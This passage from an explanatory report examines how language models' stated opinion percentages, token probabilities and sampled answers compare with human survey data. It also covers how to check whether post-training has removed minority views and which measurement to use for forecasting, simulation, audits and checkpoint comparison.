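The small weight even improves the match here, because the public's top answer happens to be A too.

The necessary weight depends on two leads. If the token probabilities put their top answer ahead of a rival by $d_T$, and the stated percentages put the rival ahead by $d_S$, then $w$ must be larger than

$$\frac{d_S}{d_S+d_T}$$

In the example this is $4/(4+90)$. When the token probabilities are very concentrated, $d_T$ is large and a small weight is enough. The fitted weights roughly follow this pattern. When the models answered for a named group, the weights were 0.20 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1, which had the most concentrated token probabilities of the six models, and 0.43 to 0.70 for Llama-3.1-70B.

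These weights are far above 0.043 because the study fits one weight to a whole dataset, and it has to work on questions where the stated percentages disagree strongly with weakly held token answers. With $t$ as the token probabilities' top answer, training minimizes

$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D_{\text{stated}})+\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \max_{k\neq t}D_k-D_t\right)$$

The first term keeps the mixture close to the stated percentages. The second adds a penalty whenever some option $k$ ranks above $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The researchers chose $\lambda$ for each model by maximizing *net utility*, which is the share of questions where the mixture and the token probabilities have the same top answer, minus the mixture's TV from the human answers. This requires human data, though using one average value for all six models worked about as well.

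The next table shows results averaged over six models and three datasets. The TV in the last row follows from the study's net utility scores.

| Reading | Same top answer as the tokens | TV from human answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 71.6% | 0.288 |
| Balanced distribution | 95.6% | 0.338 |
| Token probabilities | 100% | 0.507 |

Agreement rises by 24 percentage points while the error rises by 5, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much agreement matters, and the study gives a point of agreement the same weight as a point of TV. By the same measure, raw token probabilities (0.49) score better than stated percentages (0.43), even though they are much further from human opinion, because they are the same every time they are measured.

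The mixture also probably does not describe any real behaviour. With a weight of 0.05 on the token probabilities, it gives B 35 percent, but the model would still answer B in about 4 calls out of 100. The model does not state these shares or answer in these proportions. A researcher could write software that does, by drawing from the token probabilities 5 percent of the time and from the stated percentages otherwise, but that would be a new system built around the model.

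It is easy to make two methods agree on the top answer without learning anything about the model. Swapping the shares of A and B in the stated percentages gives 37/33/18/12, which has the same top answer as the token probabilities and a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.05 from the public's answers. But the swapped numbers do not describe the model's views any better.

The study also reports that the mixture's average entropy, 0.73, is almost equal to the human 0.75. Mixing a distribution that is too flat with one that is too concentrated naturally gives an entropy in between. Since TV got worse at the same time, the mixture must put some of its probability on the wrong options.

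Replacing the stated percentages with the mixture lowered Mongolia's rank by 11.3 places on average over the six models, and from second to tenth for OLMo. To test whether the new ranking is better, the researchers compared it with the models' accuracy on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different cultures. In 10 of 12 comparisons, accuracy correlated more closely with the mixture's alignment scores than with the stated percentages' scores. But only 11 countries appear in both datasets, Mongolia is not one of them, and some of the differences are tiny (0.634 against 0.621 for Llama on multiple-choice questions). Subtracting the score of equal shares would deal with flat distributions more directly and doesn't require token probabilities.

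The agreement rate is more useful than the mixture. *Speak vs. Know* recommends reporting it alongside the alignment score, since a low rate means a model's estimate of the public may not resemble its own answers.

### Checking whether training has removed minority views

Developers may want to know whether post-training has made less common views disappear from a model. Suppose they compare two *checkpoints* (versions saved during training). Over many calls, the earlier one answers the income question 45/30/15/10 and the later one 94/4/1/1, but both state 35/30/20/15 for the public. Developers who look only at the stated percentages find a TV of 0.05 for both checkpoints and see no change, even though the chance that none of 20 users sees "nothing at all" has risen from 12 to 82 percent.

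Getting the same answer in repeated samples doesn't show that a model has lost the other views. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* argues that models keep their knowledge of these views after post-training, since tuned models can still describe distributions they can't sample from.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that one-sided training can do deeper damage. They used questions about everyday decisions with two options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models from the GPT, Llama and Gemma families to favour one side, and tested them on held-out questions throughout training. They measured each model's default answer, its *steerability* (whether it follows an instruction to answer from a given side) and its *recognition* (whether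 it can tell which option expresses that side).

During supervised fine-tuning, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions early in the first pass through the training data. As training continued, they became harder to steer towards the other side. On most questions where steering failed, the model could also no longer recognize which option matched that side, so refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the steerability and left the default answers mostly unchanged.

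This result qualifies the claim that knowledge survives, but only to a limited extent. Dierking and colleagues made the training signal one-sided on purpose and don't present the result as a description of deployed models. Recognizing which option is collectivist is also a different task from estimating how many people would choose it, so we can't tell from this experiment when stated percentages would start to fail. The format also mattered, because some checkpoints that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training.

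A check for lost views should include default answers, steered answers, recognition and stated percentages. If the default answers narrow but steering still works, ordinary users will rarely see the minority view, but anyone who asks for it can get it. If steering fails but recognition holds, the model can identify the view but doesn't express it on request. If recognition also fails, changing the prompt probably won't recover the view.

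### Choosing a reading by purpose

Stated percentages are the best choice for forecasting a survey. Huang and colleagues found that stated percentages also tended to be more accurate than pooled simulated answers on nine behavioural tasks, and that models that ranked high on one method tended to rank high on the other. A forecast doesn't need to agree with the model's own top answer, so there is no reason to accept the mixture's higher TV. If a new population has no survey data, nobody can check the forecast in advance, so a study should report how accurate the same model and prompt were on related questions with known answers, and how a forecast that gives every option an equal share scored on those questions. It should also report the population and year named in the prompt, the variation between repeated replies, and the number of invalid replies.

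Simulating respondents requires an answer for each persona, and percentages work well for this. Ahnert and colleagues had models state percentages for each simulated person, then averaged them within groups such as women or residents of one state. These averages consistently matched the groups' real answers best. For predicting individuals on three surveys of vote choice, having the model write one valid option did best, with percentages close behind. Compared with first-token probabilities, writing one valid option raised the F1 score, a measure of correct predictions from 0 to 1, by 0.148 to 0.242, and stating percentages raised it by 0.118 to 0.233.

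In a simulation where agents act on their earlier answers, software can draw one answer from each persona's percentages and give it to that agent to continue from. The study should report how it chose the personas and whether the differences between groups match real ones, because a pooled total can be right while the groups within it are wrong. If the study uses the model's own single answers instead, it should repeat some calls and report how many combinations of persona and question get the same answer every time.

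An audit of what users see should count complete replies to realistic requests. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) adds open-text answers to its multiple-choice questions for this reason, and because an agree/disagree scale can encourage agreement. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined how six models write about 107 issues in Sweden's 2026 election. With a neutral request, at least half of GPT's texts fell into the same category on 84 issues, and on 77 of them that category was neutral or ambivalent. At least half of Grok's texts fell into the same category on 59 issues, and on 50 of them that category favoured the proposition as worded, which could be a left-wing or a right-wing position.

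When a request took a side, every model took that side in at least half its texts on 97 percent or more of the propositions. An audit limited to neutral requests would miss how readily the models write for either side, and a question with only four lettered options would have hidden GPT's neutrality. Auditors should report the product and model version, the date, the full prompts and settings, the number of replies, and the shares that were neutral or refusals. If a program classified the replies, they should also report its error rate.

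Comparing checkpoints requires the same prompts, settings and method of reading opinions each time, because a change of method could look like an effect of training. Token probabilities are convenient for this because they can reveal small shifts without thousands of calls. The report should include the option mass at each checkpoint and average over both orders of the options, as Dierking and colleagues did. Repeated sampling is still necessary, because a single reply per question can't show whether a model has stopped giving the other answers. Developers who publish stated percentages for each checkpoint should also publish the counts of sampled answers and how often the two methods have the same top answer.
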